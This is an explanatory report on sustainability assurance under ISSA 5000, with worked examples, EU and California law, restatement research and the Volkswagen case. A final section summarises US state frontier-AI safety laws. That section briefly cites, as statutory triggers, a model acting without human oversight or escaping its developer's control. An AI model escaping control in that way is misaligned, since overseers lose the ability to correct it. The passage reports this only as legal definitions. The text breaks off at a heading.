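A practitioner who gives assurance on a sustainability report has to look for evidence about its claims, whereas the auditor who read the claim about customers' trust had no evidence about it and did not have to look for any.

Practitioners have been able to assure sustainability reports under ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. The IAASB's dedicated standard, ISSA 5000, replaces ISAE 3000 for sustainability information in periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, although practitioners may use the new standard earlier. For companies that report by calendar year, the first report affected is the one for 2027. Malaysia has adopted ISSA 5000 with the same starting date (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements*,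 2025).

### Two levels of assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The practitioner does less work in a limited assurance engagement and accepts a higher risk.

The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the information is "fairly presented, in all material respects, in accordance with the applicable criteria". For limited assurance, the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) gives model wording that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the information is not fairly presented.

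Readers learn little from a limited assurance conclusion unless they know how thoroughly the practitioner checked. The practitioner must therefore summarise the work in the report and warn that the level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. A reasonable assurance report doesn't need this summary.

Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that falls just short of reasonable assurance. Two companies could therefore publish identical limited-assurance conclusions that rest on very different amounts of evidence. The practitioner decides how much work is enough, and should do more if a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences for readers.

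### Accepting the engagement

According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), anyone who meets the standard's ethical and quality requirements can assure a sustainability report, even if they are not an accountant. An engineering firm, for example, could qualify if it follows rules at least as demanding as the international ethics code for accountants and the international standard on how firms manage quality. An appropriate authority, such as a regulator, and not the firm itself, has to decide whether the firm's rules are demanding enough.

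The person who leads the engagement needs extensive training in assurance and enough knowledge of sustainability to take responsibility for the conclusion. The team can also use outside experts. Accountants assessing the chemical company's cracked tanks could hire a metallurgist, but they would remain fully responsible for their conclusion. This partly answers the PCAOB's concern that auditors lack the expertise to judge narrative claims.

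The practitioner must refuse the work if it has reason to believe the team will not be independent. The engagement leader must watch for breaches throughout, and the published assurance report must identify the independence rules that applied. A firm may have compromised its independence if it helped the company write its sustainability report or prepare for assurance.

Under these rules, the company still pays the practitioner. Its managers often choose the practitioner too, so a practitioner who is too demanding risks losing a client.

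Managers must agree to provide all the relevant information they know of and unrestricted access to staff. If they want to restrict the work so much that the practitioner could not reach a conclusion, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires otherwise. Managers also cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through without a reasonable justification. Even if the switch is justified, the practitioner cannot disregard evidence already obtained. This stops a company from asking for a lighter check once the practitioner has found something embarrassing.

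### Choosing what to cover

A company can ask for assurance on its whole sustainability report, on one subject such as water, or on a few selected figures. It can also mix levels of assurance, for example reasonable assurance on its injury rate and limited assurance on everything else.

A company may have good reasons for a narrow scope. The law may require assurance only on climate information, or the company may have only just started to collect data on other subjects. But a company can also use the scope to keep its weakest claims from being checked. Suppose the chemical company asks for assurance on its injury rate, which has fallen, and leaves out the condition of its tanks. Even if the conclusion about the injury rate is correct, a hurried reader might assume that someone had also checked the tanks.

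The practitioner has to decide whether the scope is appropriate and whether the engagement as a whole will be useful and not misleading. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of the standard gives several examples of a doubtful scope:

- It includes good news and excludes bad news.
- It excludes information that the company could readily measure.
- It excludes information that may be significant to readers' decisions.
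- It excludes important sites.

The guidance also suggests considering how the company uses information in its own decisions. If the board discusses the tanks every month, readers are probably interested in them too.

These are matters to consider rather than prohibitions, so much depends on whether the practitioner is willing to argue with the client. As further safeguards, the practitioner must identify in the assurance report the information it covers, and must read the rest of the document for inconsistencies, much as an auditor does under ISA 720. If the practitioner learned about the cracks while examining injuries, and the document claimed elsewhere that all the tanks were sound, the practitioner would have to respond to that claim.

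### Testing the criteria

The practitioner next needs suitable criteria. Without them, two competent people could examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a claim is true. The standard lists five qualities that suitable criteria have. The examples in the last column of this table are invented.

| Quality | What suitable criteria do | How criteria for an injury rate could fail |
|---|---|---|
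| Relevance | Produce information that helps readers make decisions | They count only deaths, which are too rare to show whether the company is becoming safer. |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | They ignore contractors, who do the most dangerous work. |
| Reliability | Let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | They count "serious" injuries without defining the word. |
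| Neutrality | Produce information free from bias | The company changes the definition every year, and the rate always falls. |
| Understandability | Produce information that the intended readers can understand | They combine injuries, near misses and training hours into an unexplained index. |

The choice of criteria can matter as much as the accuracy of the data. Suppose the chemical company's employees had 18 injuries in 6 million hours of work, and its contractors had 12 injuries in 1 million hours. The rate for employees alone is 18 ÷ 6, or 3.0 injuries per million hours. With contractors included, it is 30 ÷ 7, or 4.3. A practitioner could verify either figure, but would have to consider whether the lower one leaves out information readers need.

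Unless something suggests otherwise, practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from a recognised organisation that consulted widely and openly. They have to look more closely at criteria a company wrote for itself. In either case, readers must be able to find out what the criteria are.

Suppose the company also writes, "Our suppliers respect human rights." This claim fails before the practitioner looks at any evidence, because it is unclear whether "suppliers" includes the suppliers' own suppliers, which rights the company means, and whether "respect" means having a policy or never breaking it. One practitioner might accept a signed promise from each supplier, while another might want to interview workers.

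Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, because doing less work does not make a vague claim clearer. The practitioner can ask the company to define its terms or remove the claim. If the company wants to keep the claim unchanged, the practitioner can ask it to label the claim clearly as outside the scope of the assurance, and should consider whether the claim is misleading.

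The company might instead write:

"In 2027 we had 200 suppliers with contracts worth more than $100,000. Of these, 180 have signed our code, which bans forced labour and child labour. Inspectors visited 40 of the 200, chosen at random, and found breaches at three."

A practitioner can check every part of this version, which is also more useful to readers and less flattering to the company than the original. As in the SEC staff's lawn care example, the drafter had to add facts.

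The company could also choose a definition that makes the claim easy to prove. For example, it might report that it had emailed its code to every supplier. A practitioner could confirm this quickly, but it would reveal almost nothing about how suppliers treat their workers. The requirement that criteria be relevant should rule out such a definition, if the practitioner is willing to enforce it.

### Objecting to unreadable text

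Suitable criteria must be understandable, so the practitioner considers whether they will lead to clear information that readers can easily find. This requirement applies only to the criteria and doesn't give the practitioner grounds to reject a report that nobody can understand, because a badly written report can follow excellent criteria. If the criteria come from the law, the practitioner will usually presume that they are suitable.

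The definition of a misstatement gives the practitioner stronger grounds to object. As in ISA 720, it includes information that obscures what the company is disclosing. The standard's examples include:

- ambiguous text
- text that is vague about something the company could determine precisely
- so much unimportant information that it hides what the criteria require

Unclear wording is more likely to be a material misstatement if readers could interpret it in widely different ways and make different decisions as a result.

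In its obscure statement about its tanks, the chemical company refers to "indications of a structural nature", although it knows from its inspection records that the tanks have cracks. An investor might take the phrase to mean anything from surface marks to imminent collapse. The practitioner could reasonably call this a misstatement and ask the company to write "cracks".

The practitioner would have much weaker grounds for objecting to the rest of the sentence, which is long and awkward but gives a patient reader the facts. Like ISA 720, the standard has no readability test.

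The practitioner's duties also depend on the reporting framework. The practitioner must consider the report's overall presentation, structure and content if the framework calls for fair presentation, but not if it calls only for compliance with a list of requirements. Even then, a practitioner who concludes that the information is misleading must raise the matter with management.

A practitioner can object to writing that obscures an important fact, but has little basis for objecting to writing that is just tedious. Even a successful objection may not produce clearer text, because the company can delete a misstated passage instead of rewriting it. The deletion would be another misstatement if the criteria require the information, but otherwise readers may just end up with less information.

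### Assessing risks and gathering evidence

Up to this point, the practitioner's work is much the same at both levels. The main differences begin when the practitioner considers where the report might be wrong.

| Step | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the engagement | Check independence, competence and access to evidence, and expect to reach a meaningful level of assurance. | Check independence, competence and access to evidence. |
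| Settle the scope | Decide whether it is appropriate. | Do the same. |
| Test the criteria | Apply the five qualities. | Do the same. |
| Assess risks | Consider how each disclosure, such as the injury rate, could be wrong. | Consider each claim within the disclosure, such as that the company counted every injury and recorded the hours correctly. |
| Understand the company's controls | Ask staff about them. | Ask staff and use other methods, such as following one injury report through the system. |
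| Compare figures with expectations | Check that trends go in a plausible direction, and ask managers about surprises. | Form an expectation precise enough to reveal a material error, and get evidence for managers' explanations. |
| Check estimates and forecasts | Consider whether the methods are appropriate and consistent. | Test the methods, assumptions and data, make an independent estimate, or look at what happened later. |
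| Conclude | State whether anything suggests a material misstatement. | State whether the information meets the criteria. |
| Report | Summarise the work. | No summary required. |

At both levels, the practitioner must compare the published information with the company's underlying records. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must also treat the possibility that managers overrode the company's controls as a serious fraud risk, and test the adjustments managers made while preparing the report. Neither level requires the practitioner to decide whether the company will achieve its targets.

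The company reports that its employees' injury rate fell from 4.0 to 3.0 per million hours worked. But its site managers had wrongly recorded six injuries as first-aid cases, which the criteria exclude. Including those six gives 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 4.0, so the rate did not improve.

A practitioner giving limited assurance would recompute the rate and compare the 18 injuries with the company's injury register and the 6 million hours with its payroll. Everything would match, because the register contains the same error. The practitioner might notice that injuries had fallen by a quarter although employees had worked as many hours as before. The managers might attribute the drop to a new training course. The practitioner would have to consider whether that explanation was enough, and might accept it.

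A practitioner giving reasonable assurance would separately consider the risk that the company had left out injuries. If managers' bonuses depended on the injury rate, that risk would probably be high, and the practitioner would then have to test directly for missing injuries, for example by examining a sample of the cases that site clinics had classed as first aid.

Suppose there were 300 such cases, including the six errors. A random sample of 10 would include at least one error about 19% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 91% of the time. The standard does not set sample sizes, and a practitioner giving limited assurance might not examine any clinic records. The conclusion can therefore depend heavily on work that readers never see.

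A practitioner giving limited assurance may do a lighter search, but would have to follow up any of the six cases they came across. If something suggests that the information may be materially misstated, the practitioner must investigate until they have established whether it is. If the evidence is not available, the practitioner must report that limitation or withdraw.

Under the standard's guidance, a practitioner can treat a small error as material if it reverses a trend. An error of six injuries may seem small for a company whose employees work 6 million hours a year, but it makes the report show an improvement that never happened.

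A practitioner could also assure the rewritten claim about suppliers at either level. For limited assurance, the practitioner might compare the list of 200 suppliers with the company's purchasing records, look at a few signed codes, and ask how the company chose which suppliers to inspect. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably search the purchasing records for large suppliers missing from the list, examine many more signed codes, read the inspectors' reports, and ask the inspectors to confirm their findings directly.

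If the company had hired the inspectors, the practitioner would need to consider, at either level of assurance, whether the inspectors were competent and objective. The practitioner might also want to visit suppliers, but the chemical company does not control their premises, so a visit could depend on whether its contracts give it a right of access.

Even reasonable assurance would cover only the company's claim that inspectors found breaches at three of the 40 suppliers they visited. It would not establish that workers were well treated at the other 160.

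### Reaching a conclusion

The practitioner lists all the errors found, except trivial ones, and asks management to correct them. Management must also confirm in writing that it has provided all relevant information, but the practitioner cannot rely on this confirmation alone.

If the company corrects the injury rate to 4.0, the practitioner can issue a clean conclusion and does not have to mention the original figure. If the company refuses, the result depends on how much of the information is wrong:

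- **Qualified conclusion:** The information is acceptable "except for" a particular matter. This would suit an incorrect injury rate in an otherwise sound sustainability report.
- **Adverse conclusion:** The problem is so serious and widespread that the information as a whole does not meet the criteria. This might apply if the injury rate was the only figure in the scope.
- **Disclaimer of conclusion:** The practitioner could not obtain enough evidence, and the possible effects are serious and widespread. This might happen if the company had lost its injury records.

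Errors in prose count as much as errors in figures, but are harder to add up. The practitioner can mark them on a copy of the report and look for a pattern. A series of small exaggerations may mislead readers if they all make the company look better.

### What the law requires

The European Union requires large companies to obtain limited assurance on their sustainability reporting. An amendment, *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, restricts the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover of more than €450 million.

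The earlier law planned a move from limited to reasonable assurance. It required the European Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028, after assessing whether the move was feasible for auditors and companies. The amendment removes that requirement, with the stated aim of avoiding an increase in companies' assurance costs, so limited assurance, the cheaper level, will remain indefinitely.

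The Commission must still adopt a standard for limited assurance, but the amendment moved the deadline from October 1, 2026 to July 1, 2027. The amended article does not require it to copy ISSA 5000. The European Union's *Article 26a Assurance standards for sustainability reporting* lets member states apply their own standards until the Commission adopts one. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* notes that companies and auditors can also refer to guidelines that a committee of European audit regulators issued in September 2024.

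Member states have until March 19, 2027 to put most of the amendment into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). EFRAG's *European Commission Publishes Delegated Act on Revised ESRS and Voluntary Sustainability* reports that the reporting standards used as criteria will be simplified for financial years from January 1, 2027. Companies will publish their first reports under the amended directive in 2028, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update*.

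The EU's rules on who may provide this assurance are stricter than ISSA 5000's in one respect. An audit firm that does the work must appoint at least one partner who is an approved statutory auditor. That partner may also lead the financial audit.

EU law also gives practitioners a somewhat firmer basis for objecting to unclear text. Its reporting standards must require information to be understandable, and the practitioner gives an opinion on whether the company followed those standards. But the EU is concerned that assurance makes reports longer, and one aim of the revised standards is to reduce the risk that practitioners inadvertently encourage companies to report unnecessary information. The revised standards will also favour figures over narrative where possible, which should make reports easier to check but may leave less room for explanation.

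Companies may omit some sensitive information, such as trade secrets and classified material. In exceptional cases they may also omit information if disclosing it would seriously harm their commercial position and readers can still get a fair and balanced understanding without it. They must disclose that they have used an exemption and reconsider it every year. Assurance also covers these omissions, so someone outside the company can question whether the information qualifies for an exemption.

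Another limit affects claims like the one about suppliers. When a company requests information for sustainability reporting, a supplier with no more than 1,000 employees can refuse to provide more than the EU's voluntary reporting standard contains. The practitioner must respect that right when giving an opinion. The chemical company might therefore have to use estimates for some smaller suppliers. The limit does not apply to information it requests for other purposes, such as checking suppliers for human rights abuses.

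California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, as enacted in 2023, applies to companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. It calls for limited assurance from 2026, and reasonable assurance from 2030, on the greenhouse gases that companies emit directly and through the energy they buy. A practitioner can recompute these emissions figures much like an injury rate. California planned for the higher level of assurance that the EU has abandoned, but only for these figures, not for a whole sustainability report.

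## Whether sustainability assurance makes reports more reliable

Assurance seems to make reported carbon emissions more accurate, and it helps companies find some of their past mistakes. The evidence on other subjects is weaker. Researchers have studied figures far more than prose, and the companies that buy assurance may already have been more careful. The studies also predate ISSA 5000, so they cover assurance under older standards.

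### How many companies buy assurance

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and two other accounting bodies review the sustainability reporting of about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. Three-quarters of these companies obtained some assurance for 2024, according to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026). The table also includes the review's figures for the 100 largest US companies, taken from Morrison's *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026).

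| 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with assurance on at least some information | 75% | 88% |
| Share of assurance that was limited | 83% | 99% |
| Share of assurance that audit firms provided | 59% | 32% |

Only 51% of companies worldwide had assurance in 2019. The review attributes much of the latest increase to new legal requirements in Turkey and India.

Many companies pay a practitioner to check only part of their information. IFAC (2024) found that 97% of companies with assurance had it for their greenhouse gas emissions, but only 51% had it for all four categories IFAC tracked. A company can therefore count as assured even if nobody has checked what it says about its suppliers or its storage tanks.

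Assurance can also come late. In the United States, assured sustainability information appeared an average of 124 days after the financial audit report. An investor who reads a company's audited accounts in February might not see its assured sustainability information until June.

### Counting corrections

Researchers can't see how many errors a sustainability report contains, so they count restatements, which are changes a company makes in a later report to information it has already published. Some restatements correct errors, and others reflect a new method or definition.

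Companies often restate figures in their sustainability reports. Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2020), in *Restatement of CSR Reports*, studied reports that some of the world's 250 largest companies published between 2006 and 2013, and found that 37% contained restatements. The median restated report changed four figures, and the median change was 9.6%. By comparison, 3.1% of the 1,000 largest US companies restated their financial statements in 2010.

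It is hard to tell whether a restatement is good or bad news. Suppose three companies each make ten errors in a draft. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Corrected before publication | Corrected in a later report | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured company A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Assured company B | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Unassured company C | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Researchers can see only the middle column. They would count three corrections each at A and B, although B published twice as many errors. Company C would look the most reliable, even though it left the most errors uncorrected.

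Assured reports are more likely to contain restatements. Michelon, Patten and Romi, in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, examined 1,200 reports that large US companies published between 2010 and 2014. Of the 290 assured reports, 99 (34%) contained a restatement, compared with 78 (9%) of the 910 others.

After allowing for report length, company size and other factors, they found that the odds of correcting an error were 3.77 times as high with assurance. If 10 in 100 unassured reports corrected an error, this would mean that about 30 in 100 assured reports did, so corrections would be about 3 times as common, not 3.77 times. The odds of a restatement due to a new method were only 1.72 times as high with assurance.

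Brian Ballou and three colleagues found a smaller difference when they analysed 2,339 reports from 42 countries. The odds of correcting an error were 1.87 times as high with assurance, according to their research summary in Journal of Accountancy, *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (2019).

These results could mean that practitioners find old errors, or that companies with assurance write worse first drafts. The timing favours the first explanation. Michelon and colleagues tested whether corrections depended on assurance in the current year or the year before, and found a link only with the current year. If companies with assurance wrote worse first drafts, the previous year's assurance should have helped to predict corrections too.

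A few companies also provide direct evidence. In 2015, for example, the fragrance company Givaudan corrected its 2014 figures for energy, groundwater and several other items, and said that EY had found the errors during its assurance work.

But practitioners evidently also miss errors. Restatements were more common even among companies that had bought assurance before, so some of the figures they corrected had probably already been assured.

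### Which practitioners find more errors

Ballou and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an error were about twice as high when an accounting firm provided the assurance as when another practitioner did. Errors were also less likely to recur after assurance by an accounting firm, and the study found no similar preventive effect for other practitioners. *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, by Bentley‐Goode, Simnett and colleagues, also linked accounting firms to more restatements, using data from 32 countries.

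Michelon and colleagues found no such difference in how often US companies corrected errors. They add that accounting firms charge significantly more. On this evidence, a company that needs an engineer to understand its emissions may not gain much by hiring an accountant instead.

### Corrections as advertising

Michelon and colleagues suspect that assurance practitioners use restatements to promote their services, because a published correction shows that sustainability reports contain errors and suggests that assurance is the remedy. They point to corrections too small to matter to most readers, some as small as 0.02%, the equivalent of 20 tonnes in a total of 100,000. The odds of a restatement smaller than 5% were 2.8 times as high with assurance as without it.

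However, a conscientious practitioner would find small errors too. The evidence on new business also fits the theory poorly. Practitioners were more likely to gain clients in the year after a restatement, but the link was clear only for changes of method and for restatements larger than 5%. It was not statistically significant for small restatements or error corrections, which should have attracted the most clients if the theory were right.

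The direction of the corrections is more informative. Pinnuck and colleagues found that companies correcting errors had more often overstated their performance than understated it, and that companies with assurance were more likely to correct overstatements. A company has little reason to volunteer that it did worse than it claimed, so this suggests assurance practitioners had some influence. In Michelon and colleagues' US sample, however, assurance made corrections in both directions more likely.

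All these studies count changes to figures, and 286 of the 307 restatements in the US sample involved environmental data. The studies therefore provide little evidence about narrative claims such as "Our suppliers respect human rights." If a practitioner persuades the company to drop that sentence from next year's report, researchers have no restatement to count.

### Careful companies or effective checks

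Comparing companies that chose assurance with companies that didn't can exaggerate the effect of assurance. A company with a conscientious environmental manager might both hire a practitioner and correct more errors, even if the practitioner contributed nothing.

Michelon and colleagues compared 186 assured reports with 186 unassured ones from companies that were similar in other measurable ways. The assured reports still contained more restatements. This method accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as size, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how conscientious the managers are.

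Gipper, Ross and Shi (2025) found in *ESG assurance in the United States* that a company's decision to buy assurance depended mainly on whether it had adopted a reporting framework and on what its peers did. Company characteristics that earlier research had emphasised played only a minor role. If companies mostly copy their peers, those with assurance may not be much more careful than those without it, although adopting a framework could be a sign of care.

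Two of these researchers also worked on a more direct test. In *Carbon Accounting Quality*, Gipper, Sequeira and Shi used each company's industry and output to estimate what it should emit. They treated a smaller gap between this estimate and the reported figure as a sign of better carbon accounting. According to Gelfand (2024), in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention*, assurance improved the quality of reported emissions by 26% for companies' direct emissions and 34% for emissions from the energy they buy.

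This measure can't separate reporting errors from real differences between companies. If the model predicts that the chemical company emits 100,000 tonnes and the company reports 80,000, the gap may be an error, or the company may have cleaner equipment than its competitors. The researchers also used two survey-based measures of quality and again found that accounting was better with assurance.

Other details make it harder to attribute the result to companies that were already careful. The improvement appeared only in the type of emissions that the practitioner had checked, whereas a careful company would presumably have reported both types well. The improvement was also larger when the assurance was more thorough. A company might still choose assurance for the figure it already measures best, but that wouldn't explain why companies with assurance also fixed faults in their accounting procedures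 and revised their old figures.

Mandatory assurance is a further test because companies cannot choose whether to have it. When Italy, France and Spain made it compulsory, the same companies reported their emissions more accurately than before. As in the study of bond issuers, comparing each company with its own past removes lasting differences between companies, such as how careful they are. Other changes at about the same time, such as new reporting duties, might have contributed. This is still the best evidence here that assurance itself improves reports, and not just that good reporters are more likely to buy it.

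Early reports under the EU's newer sustainability reporting law can't yet confirm that assurance makes them more reliable. EFRAG (2026), which advises the European Commission on reporting standards, examined 905 sustainability statements for the 2025 financial year, after a first study of those for 2024. All 905 were assured, so there was no unassured group for comparison. EFRAG used 18 questions to assess how companies had applied the standards, but a company can follow a reporting standard closely and still get its facts wrong.

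A more useful study would use practitioners' unpublished lists of errors to count those that companies corrected before publication.

### What readers understand

Limited assurance could mislead people even if it makes reports more accurate, because they may overestimate how much work the practitioner has done. Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Managing Expectations* with 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors.

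Participants read about a fictional electronics manufacturer under pressure to use less fresh water. They saw an extract from its sustainability report, in which the company had beaten its target, along with either a limited assurance report or a reasonable assurance report. They then rated, on 11-point scales, how confident they were that the extract was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

The students had less confidence in the extract when the assurance was limited than when it was reasonable, but still more than the auditors had. With reasonable assurance, the two groups' confidence did not differ. The students seem to have understood that limited assurance is weaker, but not how much weaker.

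The result shows only that the auditors' confidence differed from the students', not that it was correct. KPMG, which sells assurance, supported the research with a grant.

The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because a real investor may never open the assurance report. Participants had to identify the level of assurance correctly before they could continue, and the limited assurance report warned them that the practitioner had done substantially less work. If they still trusted limited assurance too much after noticing the warning, then requiring a warning is not enough to prevent overconfidence.

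The students also thought managers who had chosen reasonable assurance were more credible, but the auditors did not. Auditors may know that most companies buy limited assurance and so read little into the choice.

Professional readers may judge the levels of assurance better than the students did. Quick and Inwinkl (2020), in *Assurance on CSR reports*, found that bank directors recognised the difference between the levels and preferred reasonable assurance. The students also recognised the difference but misjudged its size, so this finding doesn't show that the directors would do better.

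### The charge of managerial capture

Some critics argue that managers control the assurance process that is supposed to hold them to account, which they call managerial capture. Michelon and colleagues cite O'Dwyer and Owen, and Boiral and Gendron, among the researchers who question whether assurance is meant only to make reports credible.

The critics' best evidence is that companies help set the scope of their own assurance. Baier and colleagues note that a company does not have to request assurance on the subjects that matter most to readers, and that it decides with the practitioner how much work to do. More work makes the practitioner more likely to find a problem.

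Managers can also influence the criteria. CFA Institute (2024), a body for investment professionals, compares two companies. The practitioner for Siemens Healthineers used the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, which many companies follow. For Coca-Cola's 2022 report, the criteria included the company's own manuals, and investors had to look in the appendices to find this out. The people whose performance is under review may have helped write such manuals, although the manuals may still be sensible.

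Practitioners also have their own interests. *Seeking legitimacy for new assurance forms* (O'Dwyer, Owen and Unerman, 2011) is a study of a large professional services firm. According to Michelon and colleagues, practitioners showed managers how poor their data were to demonstrate the value of assurance. They also changed the wording of their published statements because readers were not responding to them.

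Defenders reply that the profession has safeguards against capture. Susan Coffey, a senior figure in the American and British accounting bodies that work with IFAC, attributes auditors' reputation to their certification and to rules on integrity and independence. She has an interest in the matter because she represents the firms that sell the service. Still, companies also pay their financial auditors, and few people think this makes financial audits worthless.

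The restatement studies better support the defenders. Michelon and colleagues found that companies were more likely to keep the same practitioner in the year after a restatement, especially one larger than 5%. If managers punished strict practitioners, they would tend to replace the practitioner after an embarrassing correction.

That is a fair answer to the claim that practitioners have too much to lose by finding errors, but it doesn't answer the criticism about scope. A practitioner can be strict about carbon emissions while nobody checks the cracked tanks. The concentration of assurance on greenhouse gases is consistent with managers avoiding awkward subjects, but Gipper offers an innocent explanation in Gelfand's article, that environmental data are easier to quantify and financial regulation emphasises them.

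### Volkswagen before the emissions scandal

Volkswagen's sustainability report for 2014 had 156 pages and included an independent limited assurance report, according to an online summary, *Volkswagen AG 2014 Sustainability Report*. In its annual report, Volkswagen said it had again ranked very highly in the most important international sustainability ratings. It repeated its aim of becoming the world's most sustainable carmaker by 2018 in a shorter brochure, *Sustainability 2014 at a Glance* (2015).

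In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software fully controlled emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases, only during the tests.

The brochure gave the average carbon dioxide emissions of the company's new cars as 126 grams per kilometre in the EU, 163 in China and 168 in the United States. It gave no figure for nitrogen oxides, so a practitioner could have checked every environmental figure in it without discovering the deception.

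Suppose Volkswagen had also published its cars' nitrogen oxide emissions and included them in the scope of the assurance. A practitioner giving limited assurance would probably have compared them with the official test results. The figures would have matched, because the software was designed to produce good test results. The practitioner would have had to test cars on the road or examine the software to discover the problem, and neither is a normal part of checking a sustainability report.

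A practitioner would have had a better chance of finding the problem by checking a claim that the cars complied with the law. But one who relied on asking managers and engineers might have received a false answer. Similarly, Vale allegedly misled the people who checked its dams.

The Volkswagen case is therefore weak evidence that practitioners do their agreed work badly, but stronger evidence that this work can miss the most important fact about a company. Readers who took the assurance conclusion on the sustainability report as a sign of the company's general honesty were relying on something nobody had checked.

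The cost soon appeared in the audited accounts. PwC's *Auditors’ Report* (2016) refers to €14.8 billion that Volkswagen set aside in 2015 for warranties and legal risks. PwC warned that the accounts might have to change if the continuing investigation showed that board members had known earlier.

For its 2017 nonfinancial reporting, Volkswagen again chose limited assurance, which PwC provided, rather than the higher level (Volkswagen, 2018).

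## What AI laws and codes require of safety documents

By law, AI developers must now publish documents about the risks of their most capable models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the subject, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. None of these texts requires developers to write their public safety documents in plain language. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, starting in 2028.

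The state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version closely follows California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later.

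### Which developers and risks the state laws cover

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Because this threshold measures computing power rather than what a model can do, a developer that built a dangerous model with less computing power than that would escape all three laws. The California law, as copied in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

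The safety documents concern only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
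- escaped the control of its developer or user

A developer can therefore comply fully without writing about, for example, a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health.

### What developers must write

The table shows the documents that all three states require from large frontier developers.

| Document | Main contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | How the developer approaches ten subjects, including which capabilities it treats as dangerous, which safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators | Anyone, on the developer's website, with redactions |
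| Transparency report, published by the time a new model is released | Basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Anyone, on the developer's website, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from the developer's own use of its models, normally every three months | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use | State officials, and other authorities they send it to |
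| Report of a critical safety incident | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short description | State officials, and other authorities they send it to |

The laws require only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer does not have to publish a risk report, meaning its full written argument about how much risk its models pose and why.

Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, and the state can fine them if they don't. But the laws set no minimum standard for what a framework promises, so a vague promise is safer for the developer than a precise one. Suppose a developer writes, "We will not release any model that completes more than 10 of our 50 hacking tasks." Anyone with the test results can tell whether the developer kept this promise. If it writes, "We will apply appropriate safeguards when capabilities of concern emerge," a violation will be hard to prove.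 Cautious lawyers will probably prefer the second sentence, much as they preferred boilerplate after the SEC criticised the MD&A in 2003.

New York's law partly addresses this. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject (New York State Senate, 2026), whereas California and Illinois require only a description of the developer's approach. The sponsor's announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate), presents this as an improvement on California's law. More detail should make promises easier to check, but it may produce longer documents, as new SEC requirements did.

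### The missing duty of clarity

All three laws require developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" their frameworks and transparency reports. "Clearly" seems to apply to how a developer displays the document, so that website visitors can find it. An attorney general might argue that it also covers the writing, but the laws contain nothing like the SEC's six principles to support that argument.

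The laws also don't define the intended readers. The legislative findings in California and New York refer to informing the government and the public. This audience includes biologists and security engineers as well as people who have never heard of a computing threshold. Developers have no guidance on which of them to write for.

The required summaries could help ordinary readers, but the laws do not limit their length or require them to come first. A developer can include them in a larger document, such as a system card, the technical report that many developers publish with a new model. It could comply with a summary on page 150 that only AI researchers understand. The SEC, by contrast, required plain English in the summary of a prospectus.

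Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help researchers collect and compare results from several companies, but it does not make the text easier to understand.

The laws' only plain-language wording calls for a "short and plain statement" in reports of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. These reports are exempt from public records laws, so the public normally cannot read them.

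New York might be able to improve the public documents it requires from developers without passing another law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the Act, and can consider additional publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require a readable summary, although a developer might challenge the rule.

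### False statements and redactions

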